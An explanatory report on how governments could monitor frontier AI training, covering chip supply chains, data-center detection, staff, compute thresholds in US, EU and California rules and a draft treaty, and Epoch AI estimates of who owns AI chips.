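# Feasibility of monitoring and controlling frontier AI training compute and expertise

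## What there is to monitor: chips, data centers and people

Monitoring AI training means finding out who is building the largest AI models, where, and with how much computing power. Governments and researchers are interested because many proposed rules apply only to these models, such as safety tests before release or limits on the size of training runs. Enforcing such rules requires a way to tell whether developers obey them. A finished model is hard to monitor because it is a file that its owner can copy and hide. Most proposals therefore start with the specialized chips needed to make one, the large data centers, and the engineers who know how to run them. If these inputs are scarce and concentrated enough, a developer cannot easily keep a large training run secret.

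The verifier is the party that checks compliance, and the operator is the party that runs the data center. Covert training is a training run that is covered by a rule but that the developer hides from the verifier.

### How a training run works

A chatbot's underlying model is a set of adjustable numbers, often hundreds of billions of them. Training sets these numbers using AI chips, which are processors built for AI work and sold for data centers. The chips run samples of text through the model, measure how far off its predictions are, and calculate how each number should change. They then exchange these corrections over a fast network, apply them and start on the next batch, repeating the cycle for weeks or months.

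Developers split this work in several ways at once. They give different chips different data, divide single calculations between chips, and place successive layers of the model on different chips. *LLM-PRISM* (2026), a paper on hardware errors in training, explains that the chips therefore depend on one another at every step, and a fault in one machine can disturb the whole run. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, the run stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours, according to figures collected in *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026). Hardware failures caused 78 percent of the stops. Some errors are harder to catch because the chip returns a wrong result without warning. Meta traced six of the stops to such errors, and Google estimated that one occurred every week or two while it trained its Gemini models.

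Engineers have to find the fault, replace or bypass the machine and restart training from a saved copy, though software now does much of this. Meta kept its chips doing useful work more than 90 percent of the time through automated recovery. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) describes the fault-management system with which the Chinese company behind TikTok reached 97 percent in a three-month job on 9,600 chips. A high failure count therefore does not necessarily require a large repair crew, but someone still has to build and maintain the recovery system, and that skill is part of the rare expertise.

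The size of a run is the total number of FLOP it takes, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Four quantities fix the total:

total FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP per second per chip × share of the peak achieved × seconds of running time

An H100 can perform roughly 10^15 FLOP per second at the precision common in training. At 40 percent of that peak, 16,384 of them would perform about 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 54 days. A quarter as many chips would need 216 days. A verifier who looks only for very large clusters (groups of AI chips networked closely enough to work on one job) could therefore miss a developer who trains for longer on a smaller one. Training time also depends on the share of peak performance achieved, which varies with the engineers' skill. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* cites a run in which ByteDance achieved 55 percent on 12,288 chips.

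Because chips differ in speed, analysts add them up in H100-equivalents. A chip with twice the computing capacity of an H100 counts as two. The unit leaves out memory and the speed of the links between chips, both of which affect whether a collection of chips can train a large model.

Training produces or changes a model, and inference runs a finished model to answer requests. One training run takes far more computation than one answer, but models produce a great many answers, and Sastry, Heim and colleagues judged in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that inference already used most of the world's AI computing. The same chips can generally do either job, so an operator training a model could plausibly tell a verifier that its chips were only running inference.

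### Why proposals start with the chips

The idea of governing AI through its hardware goes back at least to 2018, but later authors repeat the form that Sastry and colleagues gave it. To show how much computation matters, they noted that the amount used to train notable models had doubled about every six months since 2010, while the computation a dollar buys had doubled only every two to two and a half years. Developers must have made up the difference by spending more and building larger clusters. A verifier can observe this physical growth in frontier training.

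They then named four properties of computing hardware, the first of which is detectability. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling and storage, and sits in an industrial building that needs permits and a grid connection. That was a large cluster in early 2024. Baker, Kulp and colleagues noted in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) that frontier developers were approaching a scale of hundreds of thousands of chips by early 2025.

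Hardware is also excludable, meaning that whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. And a chip that is busy with one job cannot do another. Data and algorithms have neither feature. Once somebody publishes a training method, anyone can easily copy it, and withdrawing the original doesn't remove the copies. Sastry and colleagues cite the US government's failed attempts in the 1970s to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm. Hardware is also quantifiable, because an inspector can count chips and look up their specifications. Finally, few companies make AI chips, and one of them produces the large majority of the most advanced ones, so a count could start there.

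Each property has limits, and detectability has the most serious ones. Large installations are much easier to detect than individual chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, want governments to treat AI chips about as seriously as nuclear materials, but they acknowledge that a lost or stolen chip has no notable physical signature and looks like any other computer from a distance. An operator can also put a data center underground or inside another industrial facility, as Sastry and colleagues acknowledge. Distributed training, in which chips at several separate sites train one model by exchanging updates over a network, makes detection even harder because no single site needs to be conspicuous. Scher and Thiergart conclude that a verifier should track chips from the factory onward and use searches for secret data centers as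 a supplement.

Another objection is that computation is only a proxy for what a model can do. Some specialized models are dangerous at small scale, and improvements in methods, known as algorithmic progress, reduce the computation needed to reach a given capability each year. Even a complete record of large clusters would therefore miss a harmful model trained on a small one.

### The argument about people

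A similar argument applies to expertise. Few people have run training at frontier scale, so a new project has to recruit from a small pool, and a project with hundreds of staff is hard to keep secret. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors named in the published credits of three models released in 2023 and 2024: 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google DeepMind's Gemini. The companies defined "contributor" differently, and the lists probably leave out builders, maintenance workers and suppliers' staff who might also notice a project.

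People are much harder to count than chips. Sastry and colleagues write that there is no good measure of talent, and that privacy and freedom of association rightly restrict what a government may do to find out. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, call monitoring relevant personnel probably infeasible. Three of the six layers of verification that Baker and colleagues propose rely on staff: whistleblower programs, interviews and the work of national intelligence agencies. The two positions are compatible because Baker and colleagues want only a few people with the relevant skills to talk, while Harack and colleagues doubt that a state can keep track of all of them.

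The strength of the second idea depends on how many of the staff know that they are breaking a rule. A technician can replace a dead chip without knowing what the cluster is training. Baker and colleagues expect a careful violator to confine the secret to a small, vetted and closely watched group, and they add that AI systems able to do software engineering could shrink the whole team. Some managers, builders and maintenance staff would probably remain. The long lists of contributors come from companies that had no reason to keep their teams small, so they are weak evidence of how small a team could do the job.

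### Completeness and correctness

At every stage of monitoring, the verifier needs to establish whether it knows about all the relevant chips (completeness) and whether the known chips are doing what their operator has declared (correctness). A site is declared if somebody has reported it to the verifier, and hidden if nobody has. A secret warehouse of chips is a failure of completeness. If an operator reports a data center as serving a chatbot but uses it to train a prohibited model, that is a failure of correctness. Baker and colleagues draw the boundary a little differently, and would call the operator's declaration incomplete because it omits a use. The practical difference between the secret warehouse and the misreported data center is that the verifier at least knows where to find the data center.

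To establish correctness in their scheme, the verifier must check that the operator ran the job it described, and then that the job was allowed. An operator could pass the first check but fail the second by openly declaring a model that lacked a required approval and hoping that nobody noticed.

Completeness is the harder of the two to prove. An operator can show an inspector what a cluster is doing, but no state can show that there isn't another cluster somewhere else. Harack and colleagues call this an asymmetric burden of proof and describe how verifiers in other fields have coped with it. Verifiers start from declarations, which contain specific claims that an inspector can test, and look separately for omissions and contradictions. They also make use of the finite supply, since each chip they account for is one fewer that could be in a hidden site.

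That last method is powerful, but it requires an accurate count. Suppose manufacturers had made a million H100-equivalents and a verifier had accounted for 98 percent of them. The remaining 20,000 would be more than Meta used for Llama 3. The subtraction also fails if a state makes chips in secret, because the starting total is then wrong. Harack and colleagues argue that a verifier could at least roughly bound this error, because the money and skilled people a country puts into its known chip production are not available for hidden production.

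Answering one question well does not make up for neglecting the other. Baker and colleagues argue that a rational violator will choose the route least likely to expose it, so the overall chance of detection is roughly the chance on the worst-guarded route. Inspecting every declared data center thoroughly achieves little if an undeclared one is easy to hide. The rule of thumb does not cover a violator who combines some unreported hours at declared sites with some hidden chips, keeping each part too small to stand out.

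### Who might evade, and who is checking

A company that evades its own country's rules still has to rely on other companies. It buys chips from one firm, may rent space or computing time from another, and gets power from a utility. Each supplier keeps records for its own purposes and has little reason to falsify them.

A state can take that protection away. Baker and colleagues design for the case in which chip designers, manufacturers, cloud providers and users all collude on their government's orders, which they say rules out many of the usual ways of gaining assurance. Scher and Thiergart assume a state willing to spend billions of dollars on the AI project and perhaps billions more on defeating the checks. They warn against inferring a state's limits from current commercial practice, since a company may choose a method only to save money. They would like verification to make a prohibited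 run take such a state more than a hundred times as long, although they think weaker measures are still useful in combination.

A dispersed private group lacks a state's resources and, unlike a company, has no fixed address. It might pool equipment that belongs to many small owners, including consumer machines that no register of AI chips would list. Baker and colleagues accept that checks built around AI chips would fail if thousands of consumer devices could do the work efficiently. Informants might still expose such a network, since it would need many accomplices.

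The verifier's powers vary as much as the evader's. Within its own territory, a government can require reports, demand a cloud provider's billing records, send inspectors and question staff under threat of penalty. Governments have made little use of these powers so far. Ansari (2026) reviewed the approaches of the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* and found that they relied on developers' self-reported figures and had no independent technical means of checking them.

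A treaty partner abroad has no such powers over the operator. It can use satellites and spies, which Harack and colleagues class as unilateral methods, to see the broad pattern of another country's investment in power and data centers. These methods do not reliably show what the chips are computing. The partner needs the suspected state's cooperation to learn that, and it cannot rely on that state's regulator, because the government that enforces the rules may be breaking them itself.

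Even states that are complying with an agreement have reasons to refuse inspections, because inspectors see more than what they came to check. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff. Their example is Saddam Hussein, who obstructed United Nations weapons inspectors partly because he feared that foreign powers would use what they learned about his security apparatus to attack his regime. The exposure is unusually bad in AI, because a full account of how an operator uses its chips would include the model itself and the methods behind it, and a thief could use both immediately. The locations of chips are less sensitive. Militaries may still want to hide them, but Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. A foreign verifier may therefore find it easier to get a list of sites than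 to inspect the workloads, though it will struggle to prove that the list is complete.

Baker and colleagues think operators would more readily trust an international monitoring body not to steal from them, but such a body takes longer to set up and has no intelligence service of its own. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites, has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies.

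Hardware that reports only whether an operator has complied would in principle reduce the need for access, but it is the least developed part of the field. Ansari finds that the mechanisms a treaty would need most are the furthest from ready. Scher and Thiergart note that physical inspection can often replace missing technology, which helps a government inspecting sites in its own country far more than one trying to inspect a rival's. Experts disagree widely on whether hardware checks between states can work at all. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* reports views ranging from production at scale within two years, for tens of millions of dollars, to complete impossibility.

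## Deciding which training runs and clusters to monitor

A verifier cannot watch every computer, so most rules on frontier AI apply only above a compute threshold, which is a set amount of training computation or cluster size. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would prefer to limit training by what the finished model can do, but note that nobody can confidently predict this before training. The amount of computation is easier to know in advance because a developer has to set aside the chips before a large run begins.

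### What the thresholds require

An October 2023 executive order required US developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP to the federal government and to disclose their cybersecurity and risk management practices. The order set a much lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, for models trained mainly on biological sequences (Rahman, 2026, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*). President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

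The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is as capable as the most advanced models and poses a "systemic risk". According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on the Act, developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing this threshold or learning that they will. They must also test the model, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents, and secure the model and the hardware it runs on. A developer can argue that its model should be exempt, and the Commission can add a model below the threshold. The Commission can fine developers from August 2026.

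California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, returns to a threshold of 10^26. Under the statute, archived as AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a developer above that threshold must publish a transparency report when it releases a model and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. If the developer and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, it must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from using its models internally.

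These three rules allow training runs of any size, but the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban runs above 10^24 FLOP, slightly less than the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. It would also ban post-training (further training of an existing model) above 10^23 FLOP. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer must submit its code and data for review and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Governments must also register every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, update the register every 90 days, and keep the clusters in facilities open to inspection.

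The treaty's inspectors could check a developer's figures, whereas the other three rules rely on self-reporting. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that an EU notification must include the estimated computation and how it was calculated. *Thomson* (2026), a technical paper on a family of AI models, makes such an estimate using the EU's formula, which multiplies the same four quantities that determine the total FLOP of any run. The total includes computation by 32 additional chips that ran a separate model to grade answers during each stage of reinforcement learning, a form of post-training in which a model practices tasks and receives scores. A less careful developer could leave those chips out, and an outsider would struggle to notice.

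California may eventually address this. From January 2027, its Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the law's definitions, and must consider, among other factors, whether outsiders can verify that a developer is covered.

### From FLOP to chips

A training threshold limits a total that builds up over weeks or months, while an inspector sees a building with a certain number of chips in it. Rearranging the formula for total FLOP converts one into the other, with "utilization" standing for the share of the peak achieved:

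number of chips = total FLOP / (peak FLOP per second per chip × utilization × seconds of running time)

An H100 peaks at about 1,979 trillion FLOP per second in 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision format that runs twice as fast as the 16-bit format used to define an H100-equivalent. At 40 percent utilization, the thresholds correspond to these numbers of chips:

| Threshold | Rule | H100s for a 90-day run | H100s for a two-year run |
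|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | US order (revoked); California | 16,000 | 2,000 |
| 10^25 FLOP | European Union | 1,600 | 200 |
| 10^24 FLOP | Draft treaty's ban on training | 160 | 20 |
| 10^23 FLOP | Draft treaty's ban on post-training | 16 | 2 |

Training in 16-bit arithmetic would take twice as many chips. At the 55 percent utilization that ByteDance achieved, a 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP would need about 12,000 chips rather than 16,000. The developer chooses the running time, which has the largest effect on the number of chips. At Rahman's price of $25,000 per H100, the chips would cost about $400 million for the 90-day run and about $50 million for the two-year run.

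Scher and colleagues used similar arithmetic to choose their limit of 16 chips. They assume 50 percent utilization, at which 16 H100s take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. They consider the two-year run somewhat impractical for a violator. But the same cluster would reach 10^23 FLOP in about 73 days, so a violator could use an unregistered cluster for a banned post-training run even though it is too slow for a banned training run.

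### The longest sensible run

The smallest cluster that can matter therefore depends on how long a developer would be willing to train. A longer run performs more computation, but to finish by the same date it has to start earlier, with older chips, worse methods and a smaller budget. Suppose these inputs together improve at a rate g per year. A run of T years that ends on a given date then produces effective computation proportional to T × e^(−gT), which is largest when T = 1/g. Anyone who trains for longer than that will get less effective computation than a rival who starts 1/g years before the same end date.

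Rahman takes this model from a 2022 analysis by Sevilla and colleagues and separates the three sources of growth:

T = 1 / (g_H + g_S + g_I)

Here g_H is the growth rate of hardware performance per dollar, g_S that of software efficiency and g_I that of spending on AI development. Each rate is the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor. The factors are now about 1.37 for hardware, 3 for software and 3.5 for spending, so T = 1 / (0.31 + 1.10 + 1.25), or about 4.5 months.

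A strict treaty would slow growth in all three: after corresponding with Scher and colleagues, Rahman assumes yearly growth of 6 percent in hardware, 50 percent in software and 3 percent in spending, which gives 740 days, or about two years. The treaty is meant to stop hardware and software progress completely, but Rahman thinks a partial slowdown is more realistic.

A treaty that slows AI progress would thus force the verifier to look for smaller clusters. At 40 percent utilization, a 10^26 FLOP run takes about 11,000 H100s over 4.5 months but about 2,000 over two years. The formula also assumes that the developer's budget grows with everyone else's. A covert project with a fixed budget gains nothing by waiting for more money, and without the spending term, the formula's limit on run length is about eight and a half months at today's rates. Long runs give informants and inspectors more time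 to notice something, but Rahman expects some violators to train for as long as the formula allows because a faster run needs more hardware at more sites.

### Why a fixed threshold covers less over time

Algorithmic progress makes any fixed compute threshold less effective over time. Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the compute needed to train a language model to a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 10^25 in a little over two years and 10^24 in a little over four. The compute needed to train a model with that capability would fall below California's threshold almost at once and below the EU's in about two years.

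Training methods improve unevenly. The transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, alone reduced the required computation about sevenfold, equal to about two years of average progress. Scher and Thiergart warn that automating AI research could increase the average rate. Chips also get cheaper, so a threefold yearly gain in methods, combined with the hardware growth rate above, cuts the cost of training a given capability about fourfold each year.

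Cluster thresholds have the same problem. To keep covering the same capabilities, the draft treaty's limit of 16 H100-equivalents would have to fall below a single chip within three years. Scher and colleagues therefore also propose banning research that would make training more efficient. Without such a ban, they argue, ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and they doubt that anyone could monitor those or should try. If training efficiency still improved by 50 percent a year under the treaty, as Rahman assumes, the cluster needed to reach a given capability would shrink to a tenth of its size in just under six years.

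The number of models above a fixed compute threshold grows because developers keep using more compute for training. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with scenarios ranging from 10 to 80, and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Meanwhile, a given capability requires less and less compute. A regulator who leaves the threshold unchanged will therefore have more models to oversee every year and will still miss capable ones below it.

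Raising the threshold would limit the workload, but lowering it would account for algorithmic progress. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025) argue in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that such efficiency gains have an access effect, letting more developers afford a given capability, and a performance effect, letting every developer get more from the same budget. The largest spenders therefore tend to discover new capabilities first, including dangerous ones, and smaller developers reproduce them later.

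A rule's threshold can rise with the frontier if the rule is meant to warn of new dangers, but it has to fall if the rule is meant to keep a known dangerous capability out of reach. California's yearly review appears to serve the first purpose, since it is supposed to keep the definition of a "frontier model" at the frontier of development. In the same law, the legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier might also become dangerous, and that this might require further legislation.

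Pilz and colleagues' argument is a conceptual model that assumes all developers have equal access to better methods and that more computation keeps improving performance in useful ways. Where performance reaches a ceiling, small developers catch up. Pilz and colleagues also note exceptions to the rule that the largest models become dangerous first. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, took only about 10^20 FLOP to train, a thousandth of even the US order's special limit for biological models. They think similar tools could help someone develop a biological weapon.

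### Computation spent after pretraining

Developers train a chatbot in stages. Pretraining, usually the largest, gives the model general abilities from a huge dataset, and post-training then adapts it to particular tasks. A threshold that counted only pretraining would miss the later stages, so California's law explicitly counts fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes. In the EU, when a developer compresses a large model into a smaller one, the smaller model's total includes the computation that went into the original, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025).

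The Commission's guidelines are looser when one company modifies another's model. The second company takes on a provider's obligations only if its modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. For a model trained with 10^25 FLOP, that is over 3 × 10^24 FLOP, more than thirty times the draft treaty's limit on post-training. Scher and colleagues set their limit low because they counted 50 to 100 models above 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Many of these are freely available to download, and governments could not recall the copies under any treaty.

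Inference is a larger gap. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) finds that the American, European and British thresholds place no obligations on it. Yet a model can often give better answers if it reasons for longer or makes many attempts, and software that lets it use tools and keep a memory can add further abilities. Ansari suggests, as an illustration rather than a measured result, that a model trained with 10^24 FLOP might in this way match one trained with 10^26. Every answer would need the extra computation, so someone with few chips could do this for a limited number of questions, but probably not for a large service.

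Monitoring inference would be much harder than monitoring training. Scher and Thiergart explain that a verifier would have to find every running copy of a model, and that a laptop can already run small models. The draft treaty aims to prevent dangerous models from being trained, which would not address any that already exist.

Some critics conclude that training thresholds are the wrong tool. Hooker, whom Ansari cites, argues that the relationship between training compute and risk is too unstable to base regulation on. Ansari sides with those who would keep thresholds as a first filter and then test the models themselves. A filter that sometimes selects the wrong model is still useful, because the tests can correct the mistake. The draft treaty relies much more heavily on training compute as a proxy for risk, since it forbids the run before there is a model to test.

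### How low to set the line

A lower threshold leaves more room for algorithmic progress, but it greatly increases the number of places to check. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites estimates that 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100-equivalents, and that 10,000 to 30,000 draw more than 0.1 megawatts, enough for about 100. Lowering the threshold a hundredfold would therefore multiply the candidate sites by roughly 8 to 90. As of 2024, most data center power went to work other than AI (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), so many of these sites would have no AI chips, but the verifier would have to confirm that.

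The number of developers also grows. By May 2025, Epoch AI had counted at least 324 models above 10^23 FLOP, but only a few above 10^26. California reduces the burden on smaller companies by exempting those below a revenue limit from some duties. But revenue is a poor guide to computing power, since a new company with rich investors and few customers could train as large a model as a company above the limit.

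The draft treaty's limit of 16 H100-equivalents would affect universities and small companies. By Rahman's figures, one rack of Nvidia's GB200 chips has ten times that much computing power. The limit would affect few private individuals, because 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues admit that clusters of fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult to find, and they chose 16 partly because a lower limit would be even harder to enforce. To reduce the number of sites, they would move small clusters into larger data centers, where the owners could use them remotely. They also consider starting with the largest sites and working down, though this would give a state more time to hide the smaller ones.

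Other proposals would cover less but require fewer inspections. Koopmanschap and Barten compare the draft treaty with *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human*, which would each ban training only above 10^27 FLOP and require a license above 10^25 FLOP. *A Narrow Path* would also license clusters starting at roughly 100 H100s, and *Keep the Future Human* would do so starting at roughly 1,000.

A verifier could set a low compute threshold for registration and a higher one for close inspection, because security cameras intrude much less on an operator than rerunning its workloads to check whether it described them truthfully. If the aim is to catch runs of 10^26 FLOP and nobody would train for more than two years, the register initially has to include clusters of about 2,000 H100s or more. That threshold then has to fall by a factor of three each year to keep pace with current algorithmic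 progress. This calculation holds only if each run stays within one cluster, but distributed training can spread a run across several.

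## Counting AI chips and tracing where they go

To register every large cluster, a verifier first has to find out which AI chips exist and who has them. It can track new chips from the factory or look for chips already sold. Tracking new chips is much easier because almost all of them pass through a handful of companies before anyone can use them.

### From the factory to the data center

Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) explains that the Dutch company ASML makes all the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print circuits on the most advanced chips. Because ASML is the only supplier and a machine can weigh 165 tons, its delivery records would give a verifier a nearly complete list of the factories that have them. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes nearly all of the world's AI chips, mostly in Taiwan. Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design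 their chips and have TSMC make them.

TSMC also joins each processor to high-bandwidth memory, a fast and expensive type of memory that comes mostly from Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron. The verifier could use the memory makers' sales records as an independent check on TSMC's output. Nvidia's Blackwell chip, for example, has eight stacks of memory, according to the research group Epoch AI. If the memory makers sold eight million stacks for Blackwell chips but TSMC reported making only 800,000 chips, the other 1.6 million stacks would need to be explained.

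Chips are harder to trace once they leave the packaging plant. A designer often sells to a server maker such as Dell, Supermicro or Foxconn, which may sell to a distributor, which may sell to a reseller before the chip reaches its owner. In an interview in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) says each of these sales creates an opportunity for smuggling. Each company has a record of its own customers, but not necessarily of their customers. Epoch AI, citing Nvidia's annual report, notes that even Nvidia has to estimate what its indirect customers buy from purchase orders, product specifications and internal sales data.

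A chip registry would fill this gap. The factory would register each chip under a unique identity, and every later owner would have to report moving, selling or scrapping it. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for international agreements, of which seven include a registry of chip locations and six would track production. Koopmanschap and Barten would track every new chip through testing and packaging until somebody installs it in a monitored data center. They would forbid transfers to anywhere else by default, and halt production at any factory that could not be tracked. They consider this technically sufficient today because a secret factory for frontier AI chips would be too large and complex to build.

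Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes how companies used to track chips by sending employees to watch a production run and account for every sealed crate on its way to the customer. It calls this approach expensive and open to abuse. A registry covering millions of chips a year would need automatic records and spot checks. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* defends a proposal called Plan A, under which factories and buyers would register with their government and accept inspections, and buyers would need permission to resell. The essay compares this to US controls on drugs such as Xanax, and its guess is that the plan would raise chip prices by a few percent.

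Even in a concentrated industry, factories can end up supplying restricted buyers. US export controls were supposed to restrict Huawei's access to TSMC, but a teardown of the Chinese company's leading 2025 chip found processors made by TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* concludes that without its stock of TSMC-made parts, Huawei would have produced far fewer AI chips in 2024 and 2025. A verifier at the factory therefore has to establish who is really placing each order, as well as how many chips the factory makes.

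### Who owns the existing chips

No registry covers the chips already sold, so a verifier would have to start from the owners' declarations and check them for omissions against an independent total.

The best public total comes from Epoch AI. Using its data, Koopmanschap and Barten reported in mid-2026 that the world had 20.2 million frontier AI chips, of which 15.7 million could be traced to a named company. These figures are almost certainly in H100-equivalents rather than physical chips. In *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Epoch AI reports that Google has about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world's total, which gives the same 20 million. Epoch's count of physical chips is also about 20 million, because the many chips weaker than an H100 roughly offset the newer, stronger ones.

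| Owner | H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Google | about 5 million | 25% |
| Microsoft | just under 3.5 million | 17% |
| Amazon | about 2.5 million | 12% |
| Meta | about 2.25 million | 11% |
| Oracle | just over 1 million | 5% |
| CoreWeave | about 0.85 million | 4% |
| xAI (now part of SpaceX) | about 0.55 million | 3% |
| Chinese companies | 1.12 million | 6% |
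| Others | 3.36 million | 17% |

The seven named companies together own about 15.7 million H100-equivalents, or 78 percent of the total. If all seven declared their holdings honestly, a verifier would have most of the world's AI computing on its register within weeks. Epoch AI calculates that the share held by the five largest grew from 63 percent in early 2024 to 71 percent by the end of 2025, so this part of the task has been getting easier.

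These figures are statistical estimates, since Epoch does not follow individual chips from seller to buyer. Nvidia tells investors that its largest cloud customers account for about half of its data center revenue. Epoch divides this half among the companies using analysts' estimates, then checks the result against each company's capital spending. For CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, Epoch used electricity capacity instead. CoreWeave had disclosed its number of chips and its power capacity for 2023 and 2024, which implied about 1,470 watts for each chip it added in 2024. Epoch used this figure, with higher ones for newer chips, to estimate how many chips CoreWeave added in 2025 from the power capacity it added that year. As a check, Epoch calculated that this many chips should have earned about $4.9 billion in 2025, close to CoreWeave's actual revenue of $5.1 billion.

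Such methods give a good picture of the industry, but their margins of error could hide many chips. Epoch's 90 percent range for Google's own chip design, the TPU, runs from 3.1 to 4.5 million H100-equivalents. That range spans 1.4 million H100-equivalents, more than Epoch attributes to all Chinese companies combined. Subtracting declared chips from a total this uncertain could not reveal a hidden cluster of 16,000 H100s, which is enough for a 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP. To find such a cluster, the verifier would need declarations that list each chip separately and the chip designers' own sales records.

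Epoch believes that dozens of smaller cloud companies own most of the 3.36 million H100-equivalents under "Others", and Tesla has disclosed 120,000. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of the rest, leaving around a million chips unaccounted for. If someone could gather a million H100-equivalents in one place, they could carry out about sixty 90-day training runs of 10^26 FLOP each at the same time.

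Ownership also does not show where a chip is or who uses it. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts rented chips under the cloud company, so OpenAI and Anthropic, which owned few of the chips they used at the end of 2025, have no entries of their own. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records to estimate that 72 percent of the AI computing capacity sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. Some chips that have been sold are not in use, because installation takes time. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were operating.

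The total is now out of date. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that computing capacity grew by a factor of 2.6 in a year. At that pace, 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 would have become about 32 million by the middle of 2026. This growth helps a verifier who registers new chips at the factory. If it continued, registered chips would make up 62 percent of the world's capacity one year after registration began and 85 percent after two. But 20 million unregistered H100-equivalents could still train the same models as before, even if they were a small share of the total, until they wore out or their owners scrapped them.

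### China's own chips

China makes some of its AI chips without TSMC, so a registry based on TSMC's records would miss them. Huawei is the leading designer, and SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, makes Huawei's current processors. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei produced 800,000 AI chips in 2025 and will produce 1.5 million in 2026. Huawei's chips are much weaker than Nvidia's, so the 1.5 million amount to about 880,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 23 million from Nvidia in the same year. Huawei's software is also less mature, so the gap is probably wider in practice.

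Memory supply limits Huawei's chip output. Epoch expects Huawei's stock of foreign memory to run out during 2026, and estimates that if Huawei then relied only on Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at about 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. A verifier could therefore use memory supply to estimate an upper limit on Chinese production, as Epoch did. However, about half of Huawei's 2026 chips are of a type that probably uses ordinary, slower memory, so the records of high-bandwidth memory makers would not cover them.

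Huawei's output is small compared with Nvidia's, but the absolute number matters more to a verifier. Huawei's 880,000 H100-equivalents are 55 times as many as a cluster would need to perform 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, so an outside estimate that was off by a few percent would miss a cluster of that size. Inspectors would need access to SMIC's factories to count Chinese chips accurately, and China would have to agree to that.

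### Older chips and consumer hardware

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* covers only the five largest designers, and its records begin in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for the others. It excludes chips that Microsoft and Meta designed for themselves. These gaps lead it to undercount chips, but it also overcounts by including chips that owners have retired.

Epoch argues that the missing years matter little because sales have grown so fast. Even if chips lasted forever, the last two years of sales would make up a large majority of the total. Developers also stop training frontier models on old chips. The median time between a leading chip's release and the last frontier model trained on it is 3.9 years. But developers retire chips because newer ones are cheaper to run, and somebody hiding from a verifier might accept the extra cost. Nvidia's A100, the main AI chip before the H100, has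 a little under a third of the H100's computing power, so about 51,000 of them could replace 16,000 H100s. They would also draw more electricity for the same work, which would make the site easier to find. However, about 50 A100s would be enough to break the draft treaty's much lower limit of 16 H100-equivalents, and nobody has a good record of where the A100s went.

A register of AI chips would also leave out consumer devices. *Astral Codex Ten* reports Plan A's estimate that training one frontier model would take 5 to 10 percent of all the phones and computers in the world. The essay argues that not even the Chinese government could use so many in secret. It adds that connecting hundreds of weak chips is much less efficient than their combined speed suggests, because data must travel between them and each has little memory.

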